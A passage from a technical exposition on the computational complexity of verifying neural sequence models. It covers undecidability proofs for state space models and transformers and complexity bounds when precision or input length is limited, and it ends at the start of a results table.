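A word records a run as a series of pairs, each containing the new state and the action that led to it. The actions are +1, −1 and "zero", which records that the machine found the counter at 0. The machine's actual run is (q, +1)(r, −1)(f, zero). The word contains neither the value of the counter nor the state before each step, so the SSM has to recover both.

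Layer 1 recovers the counter as a running sum. The gate for the counter's coordinate is 1, and the increment is 1, −1 or 0, depending on the action.

Layer 2 recovers the previous state. For each machine state, it keeps a number with the update

$$h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the machine is in that state after step t, and 0 otherwise. At the start, the number is 1 for the machine's start state and 0 for the others. Each step pushes the older bits two binary places to the right, so the value of $h_t$ reveals both the current bit and the one before it:

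| Current bit | Previous bit | Range of $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

The ranges do not overlap, so a ReLU network can recover the previous bit. The same network then outputs 0 if two conditions hold. The machine must have a transition from the previous state to the current one with the recorded action, and the counter must be 0 for "zero" and not negative after −1. Otherwise the network outputs a positive number. Such a network always exists because ReLU networks can reproduce any finite table of inputs and outputs exactly.

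Layer 3 adds up the errors. The SSM accepts if the total is 0 and the last state is final. On the actual run, the values are:

| Symbol | Counter | Numbers for p, q, r, f | Previous state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (q, +1) | 1 | 1/4, 1, 0, 0 | p | 0 |
| (r, −1) | 0 | 1/16, 1/4, 1, 0 | q | 0 |
| (f, zero) | 0 | 1/64, 1/16, 1/4, 1 | r | 0 |

The total is 0 and the last state is f, so the SSM accepts.

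The word (q, +1)(r, zero)(f, zero) records a false run. It passes through the same states, and the machine has a transition for every step, but the counter is still 1 when the record says that it is 0:

| Symbol | Counter | Previous state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (q, +1) | 1 | p | 0 |
| (r, zero) | 1 | q | 1 |
| (f, zero) | 1 | r | 1 |

The total is 2, so the SSM rejects. It also rejects the single symbol (f, zero). The counter is 0, as the symbol records, but layer 2 gives p as the previous state, and the machine has no transition from p to f. Errors are never negative, so nothing later in the word can cancel an error.

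This SSM accepts only the word that records the machine's actual run. If r led back to p when the counter is 0, the machine would run forever and the SSM would accept nothing. In general, the SSM accepts some word exactly when the machine reaches its final state.

The construction still works if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the input length. After n steps, a counter is at most n, so it needs about log₂ n bits. The numbers in layer 2 have more and more digits, but only the leading ones matter. Alsmann and Lange widen the four ranges (the first two become 0–1/8 and 1/4–1/2) so that rounding does not change the result and six bits are enough for this layer.

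### Transformer encoders with hard attention

For transformers, Sälzer and colleagues used attention to check a record written as a triangle of tiles. A tiling system consists of a finite set of tiles, a list of pairs that may stand side by side, a list of pairs that may stand one above the other, a first tile and a last tile. Row 0 of the triangle has one tile, row 1 has two, and so on. No algorithm can decide for every tiling system whether it can fill a triangle of some size that begins with the first tile and ends with the last one.

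This is because such a triangle can record the run of a Turing machine, with row i describing the tape after i steps. A machine that starts at the left end of its tape can change at most i cells in i steps, so row i has room for all of them. Each tile describes three neighbouring cells. The side-by-side rule makes overlapping tiles agree on the cells they share, and the vertical rule allows only changes that the machine could make in one step.

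A word lists the tiles row by row. If we number the positions from 0, a triangle with three rows looks like this:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | | |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Row 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The transformer has to work out the row and column of each position. Its positional encoding provides the position j and the sum 0 + 1 + … + j, which is also the position where row j starts. The calculation for position 4 is as follows.

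In layer 1, position 4 attends to every position j whose sum is at most 4. These are positions 0, 1 and 2, with sums 0, 1 and 3. Average-hard attention gives each a weight of 1/3. The head averages a marker that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, so it outputs 1/3. In layer 2, the head attends to the position j where (j + 1) · 1/3 = 1, which is j = 2, so the row is 2. The head also retrieves the sum stored there, 3, so the column is 4 − 3 = 1.

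Layer 3 compares neighbours. A head that scores each position j as −|g − j| attends to the position closest to a target g. One head has the target i − 1 and another i + 1, so they find the tiles before and after position i. At each end of the word, one of these neighbours is missing and the corresponding head attends to the end position itself. The network uses this to locate where it must check for the prescribed first and last tiles. The tile below position i is row + 1 places further on. For position 2, in row 1, that is position 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, as in the table. A feed-forward network compares the tiles with the permitted pairs and outputs a positive number for each violation. It also checks that the word ends at the end of a row.

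Layer 4 collects the errors at the last position, and the transformer accepts if there are none. It therefore accepts some word exactly when the tiling system can fill a triangle.

This question also remains undecidable with logarithmic precision. No value in the calculation exceeds about n², and the smallest fractions from layer 1 are about 1/√n. Sälzer and colleagues show that roughly 4 log₂ n bits are enough, or about 80 bits for a word of a million symbols. Rounding can keep a product in layer 2 from reaching exactly 1, but the head still selects the correct position because its product is closest to 1.

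However, few practical transformers resemble this one. It needs hard attention, a small ReLU network inside the attention score and a positional encoding that contains running sums. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether satisfiability is also undecidable with softmax attention.

### Softmax attention and polynomial equations

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that satisfiability is undecidable even for much simpler transformers, with two softmax layers and neither positional encodings nor masking. The output of such a transformer depends only on how many times each symbol occurs, but these counts can represent a solution to an equation.

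The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. This remains true when solutions can't be negative, as with counts of symbols.

A transformer has to multiply counts to evaluate a polynomial, and it can do this by averaging. If all queries and keys are zero, all attention scores are equal, and softmax gives each of N positions a weight of exactly 1/N because the exponentials cancel out.

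One example is the equation x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's in a word and y the number of b's. The word aaabb satisfies it, since x = 3, y = 2 and 9 − 8 = 1. The five letters and an end marker give the transformer N = 6 positions, and it checks the equation as follows.

1. Layer 1 averages three indicators over all positions. The averages are 3/6 for a, 2/6 for b and 1/6 for the end marker.
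2. At each position, a ReLU network multiplies the average for a by the indicator for a. It can do this because relu(v − (1 − u)) equals v·u whenever u is 0 or 1 and v lies between 0 and 1. The result is 3/6 at the three a's and 0 elsewhere. The network does the same for b and for the end marker.
3. Layer 2 averages again. For a, this gives (3 · 3/6)/6 = 9/36, which is x²/N². For b it gives 4/36, and for the end marker 1/36.
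4. The last ReLU network computes D = 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0. It accepts if 1/36 − |D| is positive, and here the value is 1/36.

The end marker supplies the equation's constant 1 as 1/N², so every term has the same denominator. D is always a whole number divided by N², so |D| is below 1/N² only if D is 0. On aaab, N is 5 and D is (9 − 2 − 1)/25 = 6/25. The final value is 1/25 − 6/25, which is negative, so the transformer rejects.

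The shortest word that this transformer accepts is a, since 1 − 0 = 1. It also accepts all ten arrangements of aaabb. The next solution needs 17 a's and 12 b's. If we replace the 1 in the equation with 0, the transformer accepts no non-empty word, because √2 is irrational and so x² = 2y² has no whole-number solution except x = y = 0. A verifier that handled every transformer of this kind would have to prove such facts of number theory, including those that no mathematician has yet proved.

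Equations with higher powers also fit into two layers. Each extra multiplication would normally take another layer, but an extra symbol can hold the intermediate result instead. For example, x³ = 8 becomes u = x² and u·x = 8, where x is the number of a's and u is the number of c's. The word aacccc encodes the solution x = 2, u = 4. The transformer evaluates all the equations in parallel in the same two layers. One layer of average-hard attention can check only linear conditions on the counts, for which satisfiability is decidable. The case of a single softmax layer is still open. The results for two layers also hold at logarithmic precision.

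Training can produce networks that at least approximate such counting. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax transformers without positional encodings to recognise words in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The training set for each k had 500,000 words of up to 500 symbols. The best networks correctly classified at least 99 per cent of new words in the same length range and at least 94 per cent of words with 501 to 1,000 symbols. These results are some evidence that polynomial counting is not limited to hand-built transformers. They do not show that training finds the networks used in an undecidability proof, which must be right on every word.

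The counting language C-RASP can express only linear conditions of this kind. Even so, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Yang and colleagues that verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable. So the translation of C-RASP into Lustre described earlier cannot lead to an answer for every pair of programs.

### Models that feed their output back in

The models discussed so far read a word and give one output. A chatbot also reads the tokens it has already produced, so it can write its own record of a calculation. Many language models write such a record, a series of intermediate steps called a chain of thought, before they answer.

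An SSM can simulate a two-counter machine by reading the record of a run so far and predicting the next symbol. The last symbol includes the current state, and a running sum gives each counter's value, so one layer and an output network can find the machine's next step. Given a prompt that stands for state p, the SSM for the example machine writes (q, +1), then (r, −1), then (f, zero). Every two-counter machine has an SSM that writes out its run in this way, so SSMs that generate sequences are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation with enough steps and precision.

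If a model only reads its input and its arithmetic is computable, we can find out what it does on a given word by running it. For models that generate tokens with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine, for every model and prompt, whether the model will ever produce a particular token. With a limit, we can answer this for a given prompt by running the model until it reaches the limit, but it is still undecidable whether some prompt, of any length, leads to the token.

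The same holds for encoder-decoder transformers, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output token by token. Sälzer and colleagues excluded these models from their analysis because Pérez and colleagues had already proved them Turing-complete, so almost all verification questions about them are easily seen to be undecidable. They also point out that encoders are a special case of encoder-decoder models, so every hardness result for encoders also applies to encoder-decoder models.

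A model that only reads its input can reach similar power if an outside program extends that input. *The Counting Power of Transformers* considers a program that takes a word w, appends every possible string v of extra symbols in turn, and stops with "yes" if a two-layer transformer accepts one of the results. If a property depends only on how often each symbol occurs, and some algorithm eventually confirms it whenever it holds, then this program can do the same with a suitable two-layer transformer. The extra symbols serve the same purpose as a chain of thought, but the program finds them by blind search.

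### What undecidability rules out

The theorems rule out an automatic method that is both sound and complete for any one of these classes. They also rule out such a method for any larger class, since it would work for the smaller class too. Limiting the number of layers does not help much, because three layers are enough for undecidability in SSMs and two are enough in softmax transformers.

The only difficulty is confirming that no witness exists. If a sound method could certify every model that accepts nothing, we could run it alongside the search for a witness. One of the two would always succeed, so satisfiability would be decidable. Since it is undecidable, every sound method must miss some model that accepts nothing. It must miss infinitely many, because we could add a finite list of missed models by hand and make the method complete.

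Testing all words up to a computable length cannot decide satisfiability for these classes either. For any computable bound based on the size of a model's description, some model in the class accepts some word, but none within the bound. For example, if every model with an n-bit description that accepts anything accepted a word of at most $2^{2^n}$ symbols, a program could decide satisfiability by testing all words up to that length. Since satisfiability is undecidable for these classes, that bound must fail for some model, and the same argument applies to every other computable bound.

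Undecidability applies to a class of models, so it can still be possible to answer the question for a single model in that class. For example, a few lines of algebra prove that the transformer for x² = 2y² accepts no non-empty word, even though no algorithm can decide this for every transformer in its class. A method that uses the specific properties of each model may succeed on most of the models that people care about. The undecidability proofs construct models with carefully chosen weights, and it is unclear how often training produces similar models.

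The theorem also does not rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes fail to return an answer. Sälzer and colleagues note that all earlier published verification methods for transformers were incomplete. Alsmann and Lange suggest incomplete methods as one practical approach for SSMs.

### The objection that real hardware is finite

Real models run at fixed precision and usually have a limit on input length, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them. Each construction depends on some quantity that grows with the input. If the SSM's counter is limited to three bits, it fails in the same way as the request counter described earlier, and the SSM accepts some false records. The softmax transformer must distinguish 1/N² from 0. With 16 bits after the binary point and rounding down, 1/N² becomes 0 once N exceeds 256, so the transformer rejects every longer word, including correct solutions.

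The objection is correct, and satisfiability is decidable for such models. By the same argument, the halting problem is decidable for a laptop, because its memory has a finite number of possible contents, but nobody checks software by going through all of them.

The limits can also be very large. A signed 32-bit integer goes up to about 2.1 billion, so on an input of a million symbols the SSM's counters never overflow, and the SSM checks every record exactly as in the proof. If the input can be longer, a machine with four states and two such counters has up to $4 \cdot 2^{62}$ configurations, or about 18 billion billion. It might pass through a large share of them before it halts, and the shortest witness would then be about as long as that run.

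The theorems also apply to any verification method that ignores rounding and treats a network's values as exact numbers, as mathematical analyses often do. If such a method allows inputs of any length, it cannot be both sound and complete for these classes, whatever hardware the network runs on. A complete method must use the limit on precision or input length, and its running time depends on the size of that limit.

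## Deciding the questions when input length or precision is limited

A deployed model can read only as many tokens as its context window allows, and its hardware stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Either limit alone makes satisfiability decidable for every architecture. With limited precision, the proof is simplest for recurrent networks and SSMs, because they carry a state from one symbol to the next.

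### Testing every input up to a limit

Bounded satisfiability is the problem of deciding, given a model M and a number n, whether M accepts some word of at most n symbols. There are finitely many such words, so if M's outputs are computable, running M on each of them decides the problem.

Checking every possible prompt is infeasible in practice. There are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about $3 \cdot 10^{21}$ years.

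Testing the words in a better order doesn't help in the worst case. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may need a number of tests proportional to the number of permitted inputs. Suppose a verifier certifies that a model rejects every word after testing all but one. Another model could give the same outputs on the tested words but accept the remaining one, and the verifier would wrongly certify it too. A faster method therefore has to use the model's weights.

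Checking a proposed witness takes only one run of the model. Each attention head in a transformer makes about n² comparisons, one for each pair of positions, and each SSM layer makes n updates. Sälzer and colleagues conclude, as do Alsmann and Lange, that bounded satisfiability is in NP if running time is measured against n itself. Reachability is also in NP if a program can check in polynomial time whether a word is in P. This program can be separate from the model, so the model does not have to encode the property.

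### Unary and binary bounds

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the instance's description, so the result depends on how the description writes n. Unary uses n marks for the number n, so a million takes a million marks, compared with 20 digits in binary.

If the bound on input length is written in unary, a witness is no longer than the written bound, so it is a short certificate and the question is in NP. If the bound is written in binary with k digits, a witness can have almost $2^k$ symbols. Writing it down can then take exponential time, so the same argument only places the question in NEXPTIME.

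The unary and binary versions describe the same task, but the unary version measures running time against the context length, while the binary version measures it against the number of binary digits in that length. An algorithm that takes n² steps for context length n is polynomial by the first measure and exponential by the second, since each extra digit doubles the context length and quadruples the time. Although nobody writes context limits in unary, the unary result is more informative for a window of a few thousand tokens.

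Sälzer and colleagues showed that bounded satisfiability for transformers is NP-complete with a unary bound and NEXPTIME-complete with a binary one, if the class includes the hard-attention transformers from their undecidability proof. The proof reuses the transformer that checks a triangle of tiles. Its size depends on the set of tiles but not on the size of the triangle, so one network can check triangles of any size. A bound of 20 binary digits allows words of up to 1,048,575 symbols, which is enough for a triangle with 1,447 rows. Every two extra digits roughly double the number of rows.

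A triangle with exponentially many rows can record exponentially many steps of a nondeterministic Turing machine, which may have several possible next steps. The word encodes the machine's choices, and the transformer checks them. Deciding whether some series of choices leads such a machine to accept within that many steps is NEXPTIME-hard, so bounded satisfiability is too. If the bound is written in unary, the triangle has only polynomially many tiles, and the same reduction gives NP-hardness.

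For SSMs, the exact complexity is not settled when the bound is written in binary. Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is in NEXPTIME, and that it is PSPACE-hard for diagonal gates and NP-hard for time-invariant ones.

### Integer programming in a single layer

With a unary bound, bounded satisfiability is already NP-hard for SSMs with one layer and a gate that never changes anything. Alsmann and Lange prove this by a reduction from zero-one integer programming. An instance of that problem is a square matrix A and a vector b, both made up of non-negative whole numbers. The question is whether some vector v containing only zeros and ones satisfies Av = b. For example, let

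$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two conditions are $v_1 + 2v_2 = 3$ and $2v_1 + v_2 = 3$, and the solution is v = (1, 1).

The SSM for this instance has the alphabet {1, 2}. A word lists the positions at which v has a one, so the word 12 stands for (1, 1) and the word 2 for (0, 1). The state has four numbers, all starting at 0. The gate is the identity matrix, so the state is the sum of the increments. The symbol 1 adds the first column of A, (1, 2), to the first two numbers, and the symbol 2 adds the second column, (2, 1). The other two numbers count how often each symbol occurs. The SSM accepts if the first two numbers equal b and neither count is above 1, which the equality and "at most" gadgets described earlier can test.

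| Word | Sums | Counts | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | no |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | no |
| 11 | 2, 4 | 2, 0 | no |
| 12 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | yes |

The counts let the SSM reject any word that uses the same column more than once. If b were (3, 6), no vector of zeros and ones would solve the equations. The word 111 would produce these sums, but the SSM would reject it because the first count is 3.

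In general, an instance with d unknowns becomes an SSM with 2d state numbers. Every word it accepts has at most d symbols, so the bound n = d excludes no solutions. A fast algorithm for bounded satisfiability would therefore solve zero-one integer programming, which is NP-complete. The gate is diagonal and constant, so the result covers both classes of SSM.

Deciding whether a recurrent language model gives any string of polynomial length a probability above a given value is NP-complete. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* for networks with a single ReLU layer that predict the next token by softmax, again by a reduction from zero-one integer programming. In these models, the probability of a string is the product of the predicted probabilities of its tokens and of the end of the string. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time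 method can even get arbitrarily close to the highest probability. Chen and colleagues see this as some justification for the heuristic searches that translation systems use to choose their output.

Their paper also contains a case that is decidable without any limit on length. Suppose the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, and we want to know whether any string has a probability above c = 0.3. A program can go through the strings one by one and add up their probabilities. If it finds a string above 0.3, the answer is yes. If the total exceeds 0.7 first, the remaining strings together have less than 0.3, so the answer is no. The program always stops, but we cannot predict when, because no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string. It is also undecidable whether a given network's probabilities add up to 1.

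Hardness does not require large numbers. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a Boolean formula made up of three-part clauses, using a network that needs only two bits for each weight and hidden unit. According to the paper, the reduction also extends to LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network, as long as their output function has the same form.

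### Cutting out the part between repeated states

At fixed precision, words can be arbitrarily long but the state has only finitely many values. The Turing machine simulation described earlier fails very early under this limit. Weiss (2018) notes in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a stack stored in the digits of a 32-bit number has room for only about 15 zeros.

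If the state repeats while the network reads a word, we can remove the part of the word between the repetitions. Take the three-bit request counter again, which goes up on a, goes down on b, ignores c and accepts at 0. On the word aabcabb, the state takes these values:

| Symbol read | a | a | b | c | a | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The state is 1 after the first symbol and again after the sixth, so the network processes the rest of the word the same way from either point. Removing the five symbols between these points leaves ab, which the network therefore also accepts.

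For an SSM with several layers, every layer must be in the same situation at both positions. Suppose the SSM has L layers, each vector has d numbers and each number has b bits. At each position, we record two vectors per layer, the hidden state and the vector the layer receives as input. A record then has 2Ldb bits, so there are at most $2^{2Ldb}$ different records. In a word with more than $2^{2Ldb}$ symbols, two positions must have the same record. We can cut out the symbols after the first of these positions, up to and including the second. If the SSM accepts the original word, it also accepts the shortened one, and we can repeat the step until the word has at most $2^{2Ldb}$ symbols. Alsmann and Lange conclude that an SSM that accepts anything accepts a word within this bound.

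For two layers, four dimensions and eight bits, 2Ldb is 128, so the bound is $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \cdot 10^{38}$ symbols. A more careful count halves the exponent, because the hidden states before the last symbol, together with that symbol, determine whether the SSM accepts. In a shortest witness, the combination of hidden states must therefore be different before each symbol, and there are only $2^{Ldb}$ combinations. This gives a bound of $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \cdot 10^{19}$ symbols. There are still far too many words up to that length to test them all.

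If a model has a context window, the window is almost always a tighter limit than precision. But an SSM's memory use doesn't grow with input length, so it can monitor an endless stream of messages, in which case precision is the only limit.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

The bound on the witness's length has only 2Ldb + 1 binary digits. With fixed precision, satisfiability therefore reduces to the bounded-length problem with the bound written in binary, so it is in NEXPTIME. Alsmann and Lange improve this to PSPACE by never writing down the whole witness.

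A search can guess the witness one symbol at a time, keeping the current hidden states but none of the earlier symbols. It also keeps a counter so that it can stop when the word gets too long. In the example, the hidden states take 64 bits and the counter about 128. The search therefore never stores more than about 200 bits, apart from some working space for the calculations, even though the word may have $10^{38}$ symbols.

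A real computer cannot guess, but a theorem by Walter Savitch shows how to replace the guesses with a moderate amount of extra memory. To find out whether the model can get from state s to state t in at most $2^k$ symbols, the computer tries every possible state m as a halfway point. For each m, it checks whether the model can get from s to m and then from m to t, each in at most $2^{k-1}$ symbols. It does both checks by this same method, and reuses the memory from the first for the second.

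With 64-bit states, there are about 64 levels of such questions. Each level stores three states, so the total memory is about 1.5 kilobytes. But each level tries up to $2^{64}$ halfway points with two questions each, which makes about $2^{4160}$ basic questions in all, far too many to be practical. An ordinary search that visits each state once is much faster, with at most $2^{64}$ states to visit, but it has to record which states it has visited. One bit for every possible state would take about 2.3 billion gigabytes. Membership in PSPACE means that a small memory is enough in principle, but ordinary search is still the practical choice whenever the model reaches only a small share of its possible states.

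The same argument works for ordinary recurrent networks, but not for transformers, which have no such state.

### Evaluating a temporal formula inside an SSM

Alsmann and Lange show that this upper bound is tight by turning any formula φ of linear temporal logic (LTL) into a diagonal SSM that accepts some word exactly when φ is satisfiable. LTL satisfiability on finite words is PSPACE-complete, so satisfiability for these SSMs is PSPACE-hard.

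The SSM reads from left to right, but "next" and "until" depend on later symbols, so it takes the reversed word as input. This doesn't affect satisfiability, because a word that satisfies the formula exists exactly when its reversal does.

Take the formula c and X(a U b), which is true of a word that starts with c, continues with any number of a's and then has a b. The SSM has a coordinate for each subformula, which is 1 where the subformula is true and 0 elsewhere. It works from the smallest subformulas up:

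- For a single symbol, it copies the value from the input.
- For "not ψ", it computes 1 minus the value of ψ.
- For "ψ and χ", it computes relu(u + v − 1), where u and v are the values of ψ and χ.
- For "X ψ", it retrieves the value of ψ at the position it read just before, with the update h/4 + x that recovered the previous state of the two-counter machine.
- For "ψ U χ", it updates a number h by the rule $h_t = u_t h_{t-1} + v_t$, where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the current values of ψ and χ, and outputs the smaller of $h_t$ and 1.

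On the word caab, which the SSM reads as b, a, a, c, the coordinates are:

| Subformula | b | a | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a U b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X(a U b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c and X(a U b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last value in the last row is 1, so the SSM accepts.

Six bits per number are enough for every formula. Only the layer for "next" needs fractions, and it works with six bits for words of any length. In the "until" layer, h can grow beyond 1 if ψ and χ are true together many times. This is harmless in saturating arithmetic, but h could return to 0 in arithmetic that wraps around. Using "ψ and not χ" as the gate keeps h from exceeding 1.

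Alsmann and Lange use one layer per subformula plus an extra layer for each "next", for a total of seven in this example. Alsmann and colleagues evaluate independent subformulas in parallel, so the number of layers depends only on the operators' nesting depth, which is three here. Their logic looks backward, so they do not need to reverse the word.

The hardness of LTL comes from its ability to compare symbols that are a fixed distance apart. Consider the word

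000#001#010#011#100#101#110#111#

in which each block is a binary number, one larger than the number before it. When a number goes up by 1, a digit changes exactly if all digits to its right are 1. With n digits per block, the corresponding digit in the next block is n + 1 positions further on, so a formula can refer to it with n + 1 nested "next" operators. A formula of polynomial size can therefore require the word to start with zeros, count up correctly and end with ones. The shortest word that satisfies it has $(n+1) \cdot 2^n$ symbols. For n = 60 that is about $7 \cdot 10^{19}$, so an SSM of modest size with six-bit numbers can have an astronomically long shortest witness.

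The blocks can hold successive states of a program's memory instead of numbers, and the formula can require each state to follow from the one before. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when the program accepts. Every problem in PSPACE can be decided by a program that uses polynomial memory, so every such problem reduces to the satisfiability of a formula, and in turn to the satisfiability of an SSM.

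The reduction also works with a limit on input length. Every satisfiable formula of size s is true of some word with at most $s \cdot 2^s$ symbols, so using this number as the bound excludes no satisfiable formula. The bound is also short when written in binary. For s = 20 it is about 21 million, which takes 25 binary digits. Bounded satisfiability with a binary bound is therefore PSPACE-hard for diagonal SSMs.

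### Why "until" needs a gate that depends on the input

The update for "until" multiplies the old state by $u_t$, which depends on the current symbol. A time-invariant SSM cannot do this directly, because its gate is the same for every symbol.

In the example, the coordinate for a U b has to keep its value when the SSM reads a, whether that value is 0 or 1. This requires gate 1 and increment 0. When the SSM reads c, the coordinate has to become 0 from either value, which requires gate 0, so the gate cannot be constant.

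This argument covers only a single coordinate that holds the answer as 0 or 1, and a larger state might encode the answer in another way. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that no encoding works at fixed precision. Under a constant gate, b and c can differ only in what they add to the state, so the researchers suspect that the state eventually no longer shows which of the two came last. They suggest $a^n(ca^nba^n)^m$ and $a^n(ba^nca^n)^m$ for large n and m as test cases. The last symbol other than a is b in the first word and c in the second, so "a since b" is true at the end of the first word but not the second. A proof is difficult because the coordinates of a time-invariant SSM can influence one another and because the result of fixed-precision arithmetic depends on the order of operations.

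### Results and gaps for state space models

Alsmann and Lange prove the following bounds. In the last two rows, the number of bits is part of the instance, and the bound depends on whether that number is written in unary or binary.

| Limit | Time-invariant gates | Diagonal gates |
|---|---|---|
| Input length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Input length, in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
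| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |
| Number of bits, in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits, in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The NP-hardness results for fixed precision again use a reduction from integer programming. With 100 unknowns and matrix entries of up to 1,000, no relevant sum exceeds 100,000, so 17 bits are enough. The number of bits needed grows with the instance, so this proof gives no lower bound for a constant number of bits.

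Alsmann and Lange leave open whether time-invariant gates make the question easier, since their PSPACE-hardness proof depends on "until". But the formulas about blocks don't need "until", because their rules only look a fixed number of symbols ahead and have to hold everywhere in the word. Looking ahead requires "next", whose gate is the constant ¼. A layer with gate 1 can check that a rule holds everywhere by adding up the violations, and with saturating arithmetic the total never returns to 0. Alsmann and colleagues prove that fixed-precision SSMs with constant diagonal gates can evaluate every formula built from "yesterday" and "previously", the backward versions of "next" and "now or later". It seems to follow that satisfiability is PSPACE-hard for time-invariant SSMs too, and that the two columns of the table agree. The two kinds of gate would then differ in whether they can express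 "until", but not in how hard they are to verify.

The other gaps concern binary notation. An instance can specify numbers of 1,024 bits with only 11 binary digits, so storing a single state of the model can take exponentially more memory than storing the instance. This leads to the EXPSPACE upper bound. The lower bound comes from SSMs with six-bit numbers, which do not use the extra precision. Binary notation shortens only the way the number of bits is written, while the layers and dimensions still appear in full. A shorter description usually makes a problem exponentially harder, but Alsmann and Lange do not know whether shortening this one number is enough to make the question EXPSPACE-hard. The gaps have little practical importance for models that run on 8-, 16- or 32-bit hardware, because the number of bits is a small constant.

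## Transformers with fixed precision

A recurrent network or SSM with fixed precision carries all its memory in a state of a few numbers, so a search for a witness can store just that state instead of the whole word. A transformer has no such state, because each position can attend to the whole word so far, and a later position's query may depend on symbols the search has not reached yet.

Suppose a word lists addresses of n bits, each followed by a value of 0 or 1, and ends by repeating one of the addresses. The model should accept if the latest value for that address was 1. A transformer needs about n layers to collect the bits of each address in one vector, and one unique-hard attention head that uses the address as both query and key and breaks ties to the right. A recurrent network must store the latest value for every address, because the word may end with any of them. Its state therefore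 needs at least $2^n$ bits, or over a billion for n = 30.

### The memory behind attention

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, describe the information a future-masked transformer must store as it reads a word. For a given query, softmax attention divides a sum of weighted values by a sum of weights. If the model adds from left to right, it can update both sums at every symbol. Since later queries are not yet known, the memory of a head is a table with one pair of sums for every possible query. If two prefixes produce the same table, the head gives the same outputs after both when the same symbols follow.

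This table is finite at fixed precision, but large. A query of four 4-bit numbers can take 65,536 values, so with 16 bits for each pair of sums, the table has about a million bits. A recurrent state of four 4-bit numbers has 16 bits.

As with SSMs, a satisfiability algorithm can guess a witness one symbol at a time, but it stores the tables of all heads instead of hidden states. The tables take exponentially many bits, so satisfiability for future-masked transformers without positional encodings is in EXPSPACE. Whether the algorithm needs that much memory depends on the model's masking, positional encoding and type of attention.

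### Shortening words when positions repeat

Sälzer and colleagues study encoders without masking, in which every position attends to the whole word. Their positional encodings repeat with some period p, and attention is softmax or average-hard. Two positions with the same symbol and the same place in the period start with equal vectors. They form the same query over the same word and get the same result, so their vectors stay equal in every layer. With three symbols and period 4, a layer contains at most 12 different vectors, however long the word is. Each head therefore has at most 12 different queries, and the table shrinks to at most 12 rows.

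This lets us cut out parts of a word, as with SSMs. At each position, we record the partial sums for all of these queries in every layer. If two positions have the same record and their distance is a multiple of p, we can remove the symbols between them. The remaining symbols keep their places in the period, and all sums end at the same values. For hard attention, we also keep a copy of every kind of block so that the highest scores don't change.

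For example, a softmax model with these 12 vectors, two layers, one head per layer, values of four numbers, and eight bits per number has a record of 2 · 12 · (4 + 1) · 8 = 960 bits, so its shortest witness has at most about $2^{962}$ symbols. Sälzer and colleagues prove in general that the shortest witness is at most exponentially long in the size of the model, including the period and the number of bits. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess a witness of this length and run the model on it, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME.

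With b bits, the model can represent only $2^b$ different positions, so any positional encoding must eventually repeat or become constant. Satisfiability is therefore decidable for arbitrary encodings too. But the period can be exponential in b, so the argument no longer shows that the problem is in NEXPTIME.

For arbitrary encodings, Sälzer and colleagues also prove NEXPTIME-hardness, again using a triangle of tiles. In the proof for bounded satisfiability, the length limit was part of the problem, but here the transformer has to enforce it by checking that the last symbol lies in row n and that no symbol comes after that row. About 6 log₂ n bits are enough, which is about 60 bits for n = 1,000, where words have half a million symbols. The proof doesn't work for periodic encodings, because the period would have to be as long as the triangle, and the period counts towards the model's size.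 The exact complexity therefore remains open for both kinds of encoding.

### Why masking makes the question harder

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that satisfiability and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention, masking and no positional encodings. This seems to conflict with the NEXPTIME bound, since a model without positional encodings has period 1 and most complexity theorists expect EXPSPACE to be strictly larger than NEXPTIME.

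| Result | Masking | Positional encoding | Attention | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
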